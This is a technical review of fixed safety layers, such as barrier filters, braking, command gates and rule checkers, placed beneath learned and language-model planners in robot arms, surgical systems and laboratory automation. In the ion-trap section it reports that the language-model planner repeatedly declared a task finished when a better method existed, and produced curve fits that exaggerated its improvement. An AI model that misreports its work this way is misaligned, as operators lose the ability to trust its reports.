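The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter, including those in which it finished the task, and in none with it. In the sponge task with π0.5, however, the filter reduced success from 30% to 5%. Varied or avoidance training then raised success to 65% or 75%, respectively, with no loss of safety.

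The fall from 30% to 5% represents a drop from six successes to only one, which would be weak evidence by itself. Successes on the drawer task also fell, from nine to one, which strengthens the evidence. The gains from better demonstrations are much too large to be due to chance.

GR00T N1.5's results were less consistent. With the filter, it succeeded in one more run out of 20 with the sponge but six fewer with the drawer. Varied training only brought the drawer result back to its unfiltered level, although the robot now reached that level without hitting anything. A filter's effect on success therefore depends on the model and the task, and a designer can't assume that a figure measured for one model applies to another.

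Varied demonstrations also helped with obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position. In each case, success with the filter was at least 20 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. With two obstacles, or a bent gooseneck that looked nothing like the training objects, π0.5 succeeded in at least 55% of runs after the new training, compared with 0% and 5%, respectively, after ordinary training. The benefit partly carried over between tasks. When the researchers trained π0.5 on avoidance demonstrations for the sponge and ordinary ones for the drawer, it closed the drawer in 65% of runs.

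Removing the filter showed that the better-trained π0.5 still needed it. In the sponge task, collision-free runs fell from 100% to 80% after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures were 50% and 35%. The demonstrations taught the model to recover from a detour, but did not reliably teach it to make one. A 90% success rate with the filter is therefore not good evidence that the model is safe on its own.

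Twenty runs is a small sample. By the rule of three, having no collisions in 20 runs shows only that the collision rate for any one condition is probably below about 15%. The obstacle was also a single, clearly visible object on a table, which suits the vision system well.

A filter that prevents collisions but lets the robot complete only one task in twenty could be acceptable for tidying up, because a sponge left on a table does no harm. It would be much less acceptable for a robot holding a half-finished stitch, since the unfinished task is itself a hazard. Counting unsafe successes as failures, as Huang and colleagues do, gives a fairer comparison than the success rate alone, but it doesn't distinguish between a failed run that ends with the arm safely still and one that leaves a problem that someone has to fix.

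### Braking along the planned path

Path-consistent braking is another way to avoid unfamiliar positions, and it changes only the speed. In the surgeon's diagonal command, the barrier filter cut the speed towards the tissue from 20 mm/s to 8 but left the speed along it at 15, which bent the path. Braking scales both parts equally, to 8 and 6 mm/s, so the tool moves more slowly along its original line.

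Römer and colleagues built such a filter for networks that generate several motions at a time:

1. The software joins the proposed positions into a smooth path that respects the joint limits.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it plans a short stretch of that motion followed by a stop further along the same path.
3. It calculates everywhere the arm could be during this time, and everywhere a nearby person could reach, given limits on human speed and errors in the sensors.
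4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm carries on. If they do, it performs the last stop that passed the check.

The proof works because the arm always has a stopping motion that has already been checked. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop and a hand can move at 2 metres a second, the hand could travel 40 centimetres before the arm stops, so the arm must begin braking when its stopping path is about that far from the hand. For tasks that involve touching a person, the check allows contact below the energy limit. The researchers also left speed out of the network's inputs so that slowing down would not itself create an unfamiliar situation for the network.

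In their sorting task, a real arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. Over 30 runs, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with path-consistent braking and 43% with a barrier function filter. Without any filter it succeeded 77% of the time, but every run broke the safety rule. In a simulation of three other tasks with a moving object, the success rate averaged 69% to 72% with braking and 4% with the barrier filter, which kept pushing the arm into positions from which the network could not recover.

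These comparisons favour braking because a person who reaches across a table soon takes the hand away. If a box were in the way, the arm would stop safely but never finish its task. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work. Huang and colleagues also criticise braking for this limitation. In their sponge and drawer tasks, an obstacle always blocked the direct path, so braking alone could not have completed them. Stopping may also be unsafe near living tissue, which can move into a stationary tool.

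A sensible combination would brake first, wait briefly for the obstacle to clear, and request another path from the layer above only if it does not. That would keep the network close to its training whenever waiting is enough.

### What carries over to a planner that calls skills

These experiments all tested networks that generate motion, not language-model planners that call prewritten skills. The filter's equations carry over directly to such a planner because they use only the commanded motion and the machine's state. Agarwal points out that the filter would work beneath a multimodal language model for this reason. Wilkinson and colleagues already treat their network as a high-level planner. On their real arm, it proposes a path ten times a second, and the filter beneath it runs 150 times a second.

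Replacing the network with a skill would not remove the limits on sensing or motor speed either. Wilkinson and colleagues update their map of obstacles about 40 times a second, so an object moving at 1 metre a second can travel 25 mm between updates. A fast enough object may require the arm to move faster than its motors allow.

Task success should fall less for many skills. A conventional "move to target" skill doesn't depend on training data, so it can compute a new route from wherever the filter has pushed the arm. A skill that is itself a learned network may fail after a correction, as π0.5 did.

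Even a conventional skill can get stuck, because at each moment the filter selects the permitted command closest to the requested one and does not plan a route around the obstacle. If the tool is heading straight at the tissue, moving sideways would not bring the command closer to the request, so the tool slows down and stops 1 mm away. Like a planner that a gate keeps refusing, the skill needs a time limit on its attempts, and it should report to the planner which constraint stopped it. In some of the failures that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, the robot needed a longer-range plan because the network's immediate goal was unsafe, and a planner that received such a report might have supplied one.

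## Which surgical robots put fixed control beneath a language model?

Surgical robots had fixed control layers long before anyone connected one to a language model. The layers that now have to restrain a language model were first used to restrain the hand movements of a surgeon, who still does the planning in hospitals. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* that most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, and that many demonstrations of autonomy were bench or preclinical tests.

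### The layers surgery already had

A virtual fixture is a software boundary or guide for a surgical tool. One common kind acts like a stiff spring at the edge of the permitted space. If the tool goes a distance x past the edge, the arm pushes back with a force

F = k · x

where k is the stiffness. If k is 10 newtons per millimetre and the surgeon pushes with 20 newtons, the tool comes to rest 2 mm past the edge. The designer therefore has to draw the boundary at least that far from the nerve or vessel behind it.

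Other fixtures guide the tool along a path. The software splits the requested velocity into a part along the path, v∥, and a part across it, v⊥, and passes on

v = v∥ + c · v⊥

The tool moves freely when c is 1 and only along the path when c is 0. At values in between, the surgeon can leave the path, but only slowly.

Hospitals use Stryker's Mako robot for hip and knee replacements. The surgeon guides a cutting tool mounted on the robot's arm, and the arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the bone that the plan marks for removal. Because bone keeps its shape, a boundary drawn on a scan still fits during the operation if the system tracks where the bone is. But a boundary around a vessel in soft tissue can be wrong as soon as someone pulls on the tissue.

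The fixed pivot at the incision protects the abdominal wall. Keyhole instruments enter through a trocar, a short tube in the wall. A rigid tool in open space can move in six ways, along three directions and around three axes. The trocar takes away two of these and leaves tilt in two directions, roll about the shaft, and depth. A controller can measure how well it is holding the pivot by the distance between the trocar point, p, and the line of the shaft:

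error = ‖(p − q) × n‖

Here q is any point on the shaft and n is a vector of length 1 along it. A large error means the shaft is dragging sideways on the incision. The da Vinci holds the pivot with a mechanical linkage and was used in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. General-purpose arms have no such linkage, so their software has to hold the pivot and stop the arm if the error grows. In either case the pivot protects only the incision, and the tip can still go anywhere the shaft can reach.

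A force limit depends on a sensor that often sits outside the body, where it also measures friction between the tool shaft and the trocar. With a limit of 3 newtons and 1 newton of friction, the force on the tissue could be anywhere from 2 to 4 newtons when the tool stops. A force limit also has no effect until the tool touches something.

### MedVLA: a needle and a microscopic hole

The Wayne State prototype and EndoNav both put fixed code beneath a language model, but they only position a camera. MedVLA's planner controls a tungsten needle used in implanting a flexible electrode. The needle's tip is about 10 micrometres wide and has to pass through a 30 by 50 micrometre hole in the electrode. Even when centred, the tip has only about 10 micrometres of clearance on each side in the narrow direction.

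The planner is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 30,000 examples, made by altering the images in roughly 3,000 real ones. In each round it receives two camera views, the user's instruction and the robot's recorded state. It writes out its reasoning and a judgement about the scene, then names one of seven functions. Two of these adjust the cameras' exposure and focus, one restarts the vision system, one resets the robot's working range, and one is an emergency stop. The other two, ALIGN_NEEDLE and INSERT, carry out the procedure itself.

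A gate then checks that the named function is one of the seven and that it suits the robot's current state, including whether the needle and hole are aligned, exposure and focus are within bounds, and the working range is ready. If either check fails, the robot stops and an operator takes over. If both pass, the function runs once, and the planner looks at new images before choosing again.

MedVLA threaded the hole in 95 of 100 trials when its planner was allowed up to six decision rounds, and in 73 when the limit was three. Xie and colleagues also ran two vision-language-action models from the same starting positions. OpenVLA succeeded 8 times and π0 15 times. Each MedVLA round takes about 10 seconds, 8 for the model and 2 for the state update and gate, so a six-round trial lasts about a minute.

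These margins are far too large to be luck, but the systems differed in several ways. MedVLA had a gate and prewritten routines for aligning and inserting, whereas the other models had to generate every movement themselves. The gate can hardly explain the difference, because it rejected only two outputs in more than 500 trials with varied prompts. Both outputs named functions that were not on the list. Those trials used stored test examples, not live insertions. Xie and colleagues never ran the robot with the gate disabled, because a bad command could have damaged the equipment.

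The check against the robot's state therefore rejected nothing, which is a little surprising because, in a separate test on 1,000 stored examples, the model chose the wrong function in 31 of the 113 cases that called for alignment. With a similar mix of examples, 500 trials would include about 15 such mistakes. Xie and colleagues do not report which functions the model chose instead, but inserting a needle before it is aligned would be the dangerous choice. Either the model hardly ever made that mistake, or the state check failed to detect it. Researchers could find out by sending the gate premature INSERT commands with the motors disconnected.

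The opposite mistake, asking for more alignment when the needle was ready, was common and fairly harmless. It was the main reason that training the model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy on INSERT from 93.3% to 81.7%, even though its overall accuracy rose from 85.3% to 95.0%. An unnecessary alignment takes ten seconds, which probably explains why the extra rounds helped so much.

The trials also don't show whether this job needs a language model. A conventional feedback loop could measure the gap between needle and hole in the camera image, reduce it, and insert the needle once the gap is small enough. Xie and colleagues left such a controller out of the comparison, arguing that it lacks high-level reasoning and that a fair test would need equivalent decision logic around it, though that logic might be short for a task with one goal and seven functions.

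Nothing in these trials was alive or moving, so ten seconds per decision did no harm, but a living brain moves with every heartbeat.

### RoboAssist: rules around a humanoid assistant

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a walking humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, that works beside the operating table. It fetches syringes, gauze and instruments from a sterile table and hands them to the surgeon. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model, plans the tasks. All tests took place in a mock operating theatre with no patient.

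Part of the fixed structure determines when a task may begin. The software keeps one list of what the surgical team has done or will probably do next, and another of the robot's tasks. A rule links them, so that a task such as delivering gauze can wait for "disinfection completed". The language model may predict that disinfection is about to finish, and the robot may fetch the gauze in preparation, but the condition is met only when speech or camera images indicate that disinfection is complete, or a person confirms it. This is a sensible use of a fixed rule, although other AI models interpret the speech and images, so the evidence can still be wrong.

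While the robot walks, a second rule keeps it away from a protected region around the operation:

v = α(d) · v₀

Here v₀ is the velocity that the navigation skill outputs and d is the robot's distance to the edge of the region. The factor α is close to 1 when the robot is far from the region, shrinks as it approaches, and is 0 at the edge and anywhere inside. If the region moves with the surgeon, a surgeon who steps towards the robot could bring it inside the region, where the rule blocks every walking command, including one to leave. A control barrier function would instead require the robot to retreat.

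To hand over an instrument, the robot's arm must come within the surgeon's reach, so a rule that always keeps the two apart would prevent the handover. A learned vision-language-action model produces the handover motion, and a vision-language model monitors for unexpected closeness or movement. If it detects a risk, the software interrupts the handover and moves the arm away. The monitor is also a large learned model, and it took 4.8 seconds on average to respond. A hand moving at half a metre per second could travel 2.4 metres in that time, so the monitor may detect that a surgeon has leaned in and stayed there, but it cannot prevent a sudden collision.

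The last protection is a fixed supervisor that reads the robot's force and joint sensors and overrides everything else. If the force is abnormal, a joint moves too fast, or a joint keeps oscillating, the supervisor ends the skill and blocks all further task motion until it receives an explicit external reset. The force check responded in about 20 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 5 mm. For a two-legged robot, stopping presumably has to mean holding a balanced posture, because cutting power to the legs would make it fall, possibly on someone.

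Jia and colleagues tested the supervisor in situations where the cameras could not see the hazard. The robot responded protectively in two of five trials with the supervisor off and in all five with it on. These numbers are too small to be decisive. If the supervisor made no difference, all three failures would fall in the trials without it by chance about one time in twelve. The result is still easy to believe because the mechanism is so direct.

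The force check acts after contact and the vision-language monitor acts seconds later, so nothing fast protects the surgeon before the arm touches her. The obvious candidate to fill this gap is a filter such as Römer and colleagues' path-consistent braking, which calculates where a person could reach before the arm can stop.

The robot did fairly well as an assistant, delivering the right object in 14 of 15 single-object trials and finishing 6 of 7 longer jobs. When the surgeon changed the order of the deliveries partway through, it completed 13 of 16 trials, whereas a conventional program with hand-written steps completed none. These trials support keeping a language model at the top, since the conventional program could not handle the change. They provide little evidence about the safety rules, which Jia and colleagues tested separately.

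### SSP: a filter with no language model above it

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, also used the da Vinci Research Kit to test a control barrier function beneath three kinds of controller: a network that learned by trial and error with help from demonstrations, a network that imitated demonstrations, and a conventional program that follows a set path. None of them is a language model, but the barrier function would work the same way beneath a skill that a language model called.

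The filter needs a model of how the arm responds to commands, and in SSP that model is a small neural network trained on demonstrations. To allow for its mistakes, the researchers measure its largest prediction error and subtract that from what the filter permits. If a tool near tissue could otherwise approach at 8 mm/s, and the model might be wrong by 2 mm/s, the filter allows 6 mm/s. A second constraint keeps the arm close to positions in the demonstrations, where the model should be reliable.

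The resulting proof of safety holds only if no error ever exceeds the largest one seen in testing. An engineer can derive a hand-written model from the arm's geometry and check it line by line, but can judge a learned model only by its past errors. A learned model therefore brings back some of the testing problem that a fixed layer should avoid.

On the real da Vinci kit, the researchers placed an invisible forbidden zone, a sphere of 40 mm radius or a cylinder of 34 mm, between the tool and the needle or gauze it had to pick up. The learned controller took the shortest route and entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter, but went around it in all ten with the filter. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

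The simulated tests were larger, with 60 runs for each combination of controller, task and zone, and the results varied much more. The filter cut collisions to zero in many combinations, but in one gauze task 18% of runs still entered the zone. Task success depended heavily on the controller. When the imitating network had to pick up a needle behind a cylinder, the filter cut collisions from 100% to 5%, but the robot safely finished the task in only 12% of runs. When the same kind of network had to move a block past a sphere, the filter raised the safe completion rate from 0% to 97%. InteR-VLA's experiments had the same problem, in which a filter pushes a network into unfamiliar positions.

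SSP's zones are also simpler than anatomy. Someone enters each zone's position and size by hand, the zones do not move, and the filter keeps only the tip of the tool outside them, so the shaft could still cross one. In another demonstration, the arm cut along a planned line in a model lung while avoiding a sphere that represented a critical structure. The filter steered the blade around the sphere and back to the line, which protects the structure but changes which tissue the surgeon removes. A filter that constrains a cutting tool should therefore report every detour, and when the surgeon is removing a tumour, it may be better for the filter to stop the tool and ask the surgeon.

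### When the lower layer is learned

Some systems plan in language and leave the movement to a trained network. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an upper network writes instructions in words and a lower one turns them into the robot's trajectories. Using organs outside the body, the team tested it on the part of a gallbladder removal that Pescio and colleagues describe as clipping and cutting. The robot completed the task on all eight gallbladders, none of which had appeared in its training, without human intervention.

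In SRT-H, the planner corrects the lower network, the reverse of a system like MedVLA. When the planner detects an error, it sends a corrective instruction. This makes good use of the planner's ability to interpret the scene and may be the best way to recover from a poor grasp. It is less suitable for preventing a cut in the wrong place, because the correction arrives after the planner has detected the mistake. Hu, Guan and colleagues make the related criticism that learned surgical systems of this kind often lack specific safety constraints, and they propose adding filters like SSP.

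Eight successes in a row are impressive for such a delicate task, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. The tests also used organs on a bench, which do not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

In *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy*, Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4V an image with a box drawn round each pool of blood and had it decide the order in which to remove them. Ordinary code then hid all but the chosen pool from a second network, which was trained by trial and error to move the suction tool. This code is a small fixed component between two learned ones. It restricts the second network to the pool that GPT-4V selected, but it does nothing to make the movement safe.

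During training, the lower network received a reward at each step:

reward = blood removed + 5 if no blood remains − 0.02 × size of the movement

The formula has no penalty for touching tissue. The network receives a map of the tissue's height, so it might avoid contact anyway, but nothing enforces this. The work was done entirely in simulation, where pressing a suction tip into an organ does no harm. On a patient, the same network would need a control layer beneath it that enforces at least a force limit and a boundary.

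The planner did not always order the pools consistently. In one example, it correctly put an actively bleeding pool first but put a clotted pool second. After the researchers added a guideline to the prompt (active bleeding first, then the largest pools, clots last), it followed that order. A few lines of code could apply the same sorting rule once image software had labelled each pool, so the language model is worth using for this step only if it can handle cases that the guideline leaves out.

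### SuFIA: handing control back to the surgeon

*SuFIA* (Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2024) gave the language model more direct control of the robot's motion than most later designs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the plan and the Python code that set the grippers' positions, without using prewritten surgical skills. It could call functions to locate an object, check that the object was where it should be, move or rotate a gripper, and return control to the surgeon.

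Two of these functions were the main safety measures. One had the model write a new plan if the needle was not in its expected place. The other handed control to the surgeon if the vision software could not find an object or the model could not work out how to continue. The prompt encouraged the model to call these functions, but no separate program forced it to, so it could continue with a wrong plan without calling either. At least one case is simple to fix, because ordinary code can freeze the arms and transfer control whenever the vision software finds nothing, regardless of what the model writes next.

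On a real da Vinci kit, SuFIA lifted a needle in all ten trials but passed it from one arm to the other in only five. Two of the failures were planning mistakes and three were execution errors. The kit moves its instruments with cables, which stretch and slip, so a gripper may not be exactly where its sensors indicate. Replanning often recovered from this, but Moghani and colleagues note that without continuous visual correction the robot could still drop the needle. The joint controllers ran throughout, but they could correct only the positions that their own sensors measured. SuFIA also needed a fast control loop that tracked the needle itself. A newer model than GPT-4 Turbo would probably make fewer planning mistakes, but it would not prevent the position errors caused by the cables.

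### Fixed checks in live animals

In 2026, Yee and colleagues used a learned controller to remove the appendix from live rabbits with two general-purpose robot arms, which cut using an electric current. The controller was a network trained on 849 recordings of a surgeon's own instruments, from four other rabbits. The system had no language model. Instead, the surgeon acted as the planner, pressing a key to tell the network which of four phases to perform: approach and grasp, lift, approach to cut, or cut.

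Several fixed checks ran beneath the network. The controller capped the tools' speed at 50 mm/s, less than half the fastest speeds in the surgeon's recordings. It stopped an arm that came too close to its joint limits, and it was ready to abort if the shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the pivot. The cutting current could flow only if five conditions held:

1. The network's request was above a threshold.
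2. It made the request twice in a row.
3. The jaw of the cutting instrument was closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. The operator's interlock allowed it.

The robot completed the operation in three of four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position and the joint-limit check stopped it before the network could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. With so few animals, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

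The pivot error never exceeded 0.84 mm while the network was in control. The only readings above 5 mm that day came while a person was steering the arms. The cutting jaw was also closed in all 108 readings taken while the network applied current, but that follows from the third condition and mainly shows that the software worked.

The conditions on the current seem worth having. On recordings held back from training, the network wrongly requested current about 2% of the time. If its errors were independent, requiring two requests in a row would cut that to 0.04%. But they probably aren't, since successive images look almost the same, so the other conditions still matter. None of the five conditions checks what is inside the jaw. If the instrument had closed on a loop of bowel, the jaw condition would still have been met, and the surgeon would have had to intervene.

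A language model could in principle take over the surgeon's key presses, but the results suggest that this would be the hard part. Yee and colleagues' vision network for identifying the phase automatically agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time during the operations. In simulation, an unreliable phase signal cut the share of runs that reached and gripped the right tissue from 81% to 25%, and raised the share with a serious pivot error from 19% to 50%. A planner's mistake can therefore make the layer below it physically less safe, even if the planner doesn't control the motors directly.

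Earlier robots had also operated on live animals with some autonomy. Yee and colleagues cite one that joined sections of bowel using conventional planning software and markers on the tissue, and another that used networks trained in simulation to hold tissue back, pick up gauze and place clips. Neither used a language model to direct the steps.

### The systems side by side

MedVLA comes closest to putting fixed control beneath a language model. It has a language-model planner, a fixed gate and a short list of skills, though its tests involved no tissue. The rabbit operations had the strongest test setting but did not use a language model.

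| System | Planner | Lower layer | Fixed or learned | Test setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVLA (Xie and colleagues) | Fine-tuned vision-language model | Gate, then seven functions | Fixed gate; the method behind the two needle functions is unspecified | Bench, no tissue | 95 of 100 insertions |
| RoboAssist (Jia and colleagues) | Large language model | Protected region, handover monitor, force and joint stops | Fixed, except the monitor and the arm's movements | Mock operating theatre, no patient | 6 of 7 long jobs; force stop in 20 ms |
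| SSP (Hu and colleagues) | None; learned or path-following controllers | Barrier function filter | Fixed rule with a learned model of the arm | Simulation; real da Vinci kit with models | Forbidden zone entered in 10 of 10 trials without the filter, 0 of 10 with it |
| SRT-H (Kim and colleagues) | Network that plans in words | Network that produces trajectories | Learned | Ex vivo gallbladders | 8 of 8 completed |
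| Blood suction (Zargarzadeh and colleagues) | GPT-4V | Network that moves the suction tool | Learned, with fixed code to select the pool | Simulation | Planner took bleeding and clots into account |
| SuFIA (Moghani and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo, which also writes the motion code | The da Vinci kit's own controllers | Fixed, but the model decides when to hand over | Simulation; real da Vinci kit with a tissue model | Real kit: 10 of 10 needle lifts, 5 of 10 handovers |
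| Rabbit appendectomy (Yee and colleagues) | Surgeon, by key press | Learned controller above speed, joint, pivot and current checks | Learned movement, fixed checks | Living rabbits | 3 of 4 completed |

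## How are laboratory robots and instruments protected from a planner's mistakes?

Laboratory equipment is in some ways easier to protect than a patient. Benches and instruments stay in place, so engineers can measure them in advance, and a team can rehearse a dangerous movement with cardboard copies of the equipment. But researchers change their experiments constantly, so the robot often runs a script that nobody has run before. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, runs them on robots and instruments, and uses the results to choose the next ones. If a language model writes the scripts, it may produce them faster than anyone can read them.

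### What can go wrong

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes how easily a script can break something at the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A robot arm there puts vials into a device that weighs out powder behind a glass door. Programmers have broken the door by forgetting the command that opens it. If a script leaves out the command to collect the vial afterwards, the arm drives the next vial into the one still inside.

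Other hazards need different information to detect:

| Hazard | Example | What a check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The arm reaches into a device whose door is shut | The state of the door and the arm's path |
| Incompatible chemicals | The robot pours hydrochloric acid into bleach, which releases chlorine gas | The contents of both containers |
| Overheating | A reaction releases heat faster than the cooling system removes it | The heat of the reaction and the cooling capacity |
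| Wrong order | The arm puts a vial in the centrifuge before anything has put a stopper on it | What the robot has already done |
| Damaged instrument | A script sends too much radio-frequency power to a device | The limit for that device |

Many instruments have built-in limits. A hotplate can have a maximum temperature, and an arm may reject coordinates that would drive it into the bench. But the hotplate has no information about the arm, and the arm may have none about a second arm beside it. Programmers fill some of these gaps with checks in their scripts, such as a maximum dose of 10 milligrams. A new script can omit these checks, whether a student or a language model writes it.

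### RABIT: checking every command

RABIT collects these checks in one place, between the script and the devices. It contains no language model, and people wrote the scripts in its tests. Because it needs only the commands, it could check a language model's scripts the same way.

The rules came from three months of recorded commands, the checks in existing scripts, and advice from the researchers, which took priority when the sources conflicted. Eleven general rules should suit most laboratories. For example, an arm may not enter a device while its door is closed, and the door may not close while the arm is inside. Four more rules are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that requires the red dot on the centrifuge to face north before a vial goes in.

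Like the gate in SAGE, RABIT checks each command's preconditions against a stored state. After the command runs, RABIT also reads the devices' actual state and stops the experiment if it differs from the expected state. If a door fails to open and the device reports it, RABIT can stop the script before the arm reaches the glass.

RABIT can also use a simulator to check the arm's whole path for collisions. Without the simulator, it checks only that the destination is empty, so the arm could still hit something on the way. The rules alone added about 0.03 seconds of delay. The simulator added about 2 seconds, mostly because of its graphical display, which the designers plan to bypass.

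Testing a tool like this means sending dangerous commands to see whether it stops them, so Wattoo and colleagues worked in three stages. They tested it first on a simulated arm among boxes that represented the instruments, then on two inexpensive arms with cardboard and toy instruments, and finally on the Hein Lab's own equipment.

In the main test on the inexpensive arms, a collaborator acted as a naive programmer and introduced 16 bugs, each by adding, deleting or changing a line or two of a working script. RABIT detected 8 of them at first and 12 after the group modified it. Adding the simulator brought the total to 13. The first figure is the best guide to how RABIT would handle new mistakes, because the group had already studied these bugs when it made the changes. Detecting 8 of 16 bugs is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The group warns against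 treating its results as the rate to expect in practice.

The modified version detected all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would merely have wasted chemicals. It also raised no false alarms, so staff had less reason to switch it off. Another laboratory at the university had already stopped using its safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms.

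Most of the misses came from information that RABIT didn't have:

- Two arms collided because each had its own coordinate system. Converting both to a shared one left an average error of 3 centimetres. The group's solution was to let only one arm move at a time, or to put a virtual wall between them, which gives up some of the advantage of having two arms.
- A script omitted the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment carried on without one. The gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it, so RABIT could not detect that it was empty.
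- An arm smashed a vial against the platform because RABIT had allowed for the size of the arm but not for the vial in its gripper. The modified version allows for both.
- One arm silently skipped a position that it could not reach. If that position was part of a detour, the arm would then move straight into the obstacle. The simulator caught this one.

The evidence from the Hein Lab's own equipment is much more limited because it comes from one researcher. After half an hour of training, the researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment for RABIT, and the group then spent another four hours correcting the description. One location had a minus sign where it needed a plus. RABIT then detected every unsafe command the researcher tried. The researcher said that setting it up without help would have been impossible, and recommended it mainly for training newcomers and for building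 or changing workflows.

The wrong sign matters because a gate with a misplaced hotplate in its records protects an empty patch of bench and lets the arm hit the real hotplate. Seven hours of setup is a lot for a bench that researchers rearrange every week, though not for equipment that stays in place for a year. Each rearrangement is also another chance to make such an error.

RABIT also stops the whole experiment when a check fails, as the Hein Lab recommended. Its designers acknowledge that this could leave the arm holding a vial of a volatile substance where somebody might bump into it. Some laboratories would need a safer way to stop, such as first returning the vial to a ventilated rack.

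### Checking code for an ion trap

A planner can damage an instrument without moving an arm at all. Wang and colleagues built their control system for an ion trap at Duke University, which uses electric fields to hold charged atoms in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. The language-model planner, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own Python scripts instead of choosing from a list of skills, so a gate cannot approve a script by its name. Instead, the gate finds out what the script would make the hardware do:

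1. It scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands that start other programs on the computer.
2. It runs the script on a separate computer, with software models in place of the instruments. This produces a list of every hardware operation, including each frequency, voltage and pulse.
3. It compares each operation with the limits that an operator has set for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues a single-use authorisation for exactly that request. Otherwise it blocks the script.

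This method can detect violations that are hard to find by reading the code. Suppose a script raises a signal by 1% of its permitted maximum and repeats that line 150 times. No line contains an excessive number, but the list of operations shows that the signal passes its limit at the 101st step. The decision doesn't involve a language model.

The operator still has to think of the right limits. If two channels feed the same laser beam, each can be within its own limit while their combined power is too high. The gate blocks that combination only if somebody has written a limit for the total.

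The group also installed the system on a separate ion-trap experiment at the University of Maryland, using the live control hardware but no trapped ions. The gate approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in the test set. By the rule of three, this supports a false rejection rate below about 0.5% for similar scripts. The result is weaker evidence about unusual experiments, because the test set consisted of standard procedures that the gate's designers had in mind. In adversarial tests, the gate reliably enforced its configured limits, but some gaps remained outside its intended scope.

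#### Why it checks only one branch

The simulation has no real ions to measure, so its model of the light detector always returns a placeholder count of zero. If a script applies a stronger pulse only when the count is above 5, the simulated run never reaches that pulse, and the list of operations omits it.

The gate could in principle try both outcomes of every measurement. With n measurements that can each go two ways, however, the number of possible paths is as high as

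2ⁿ

If each measurement has two possible outcomes, ten measurements give 1,024 paths and thirty give more than a billion. A loop that repeats until a measurement succeeds is worse, because nobody can know in advance how many times it will run.

Wang and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only for scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements taken during the run. The initial scan rejects conditions that recognisably depend on the detector, but it can miss indirect forms of the same logic. The restriction rules out some useful experiments, such as those that reset an ion immediately based on the detector's latest reading. It still allows ordinary calibration, in which the script sweeps through a fixed series of frequencies or pulse lengths. The planner can study the results afterwards and write another script, which the gate also checks.

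A hardware limit could cover the missing branches when the safety limit is a single number. For example, an amplifier that cannot deliver more than a safe amount of power stays safe whatever the measurement result. A hardware limit would not help with limits that depend on the order of operations or on several devices together.

#### Why the planner cannot use the oven

A small oven supplies the atoms that the trap turns into ions. It runs from a bench power supply on a separate serial connection, outside the control system that the simulation models. A script that overheated the oven would therefore produce a list of operations that did not include the oven's. Since the gate could not check the oven, the group gave the planner no way to operate it.

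The simulation does include the operations of the valve that admits oxygen to the vacuum chamber, so the operator marks the valve as forbidden and the gate rejects any script that uses it. A third device, a waveform generator that cancels magnetic noise, is also outside the simulation, but the experiment requires the planner to control it. A person must authorise calls to the generator, and may approve a fixed number at once.

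Other laboratories could soundly adopt the same order of preference, which is to check what the simulation covers, ask a person about what it doesn't, and disconnect whatever is too hazardous for either. How much the planner can do on its own then depends on how much of the laboratory someone has modelled. Wang and colleagues describe building equally good simulators as the main obstacle to using the design with other control systems.

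#### Safe but pointless experiments

A script can satisfy every limit and still be useless. While the planner was reducing magnetic noise, it repeatedly reported that the task was finished when a better method was available, and an operator had to redirect it. The operator also noticed faulty curve fits that would have exaggerated the improvement. When the researchers later gave the model each physics question separately, its answers were correct.

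On an ion trap, these mistakes mostly waste time. In a chemistry laboratory, a script can keep every voltage and speed within its limits and still combine two liquids that should never be mixed. To prevent that, a gate must include some information about chemistry.

### LabGuard: turning written rules into checks

Laboratories already have much of this safety knowledge in manuals and on chemical labels, but it is written in sentences that a controller can't use. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate these sentences into structured rules, which ordinary code then enforces. The translation is done beforehand, and the model isn't used while the robot is moving.

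One rule for hydrochloric acid warns against mixing it with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. LabGuard turns it into six entries:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
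| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Before the robot pours acid into a beaker, the software looks up the beaker's recorded contents and blocks the pour if they include bleach. The check uses a table of incompatible pairs and does not simulate the reaction, so it cannot block a dangerous pair missing from the table.

The model can get one entry in the rule wrong even when the others are right. If it omits "transfer" from the actions, the rule still stops the robot from pouring the acid, but not from adding it with a pipette. If it sets the response to "log", the software records the chlorine release without preventing it.

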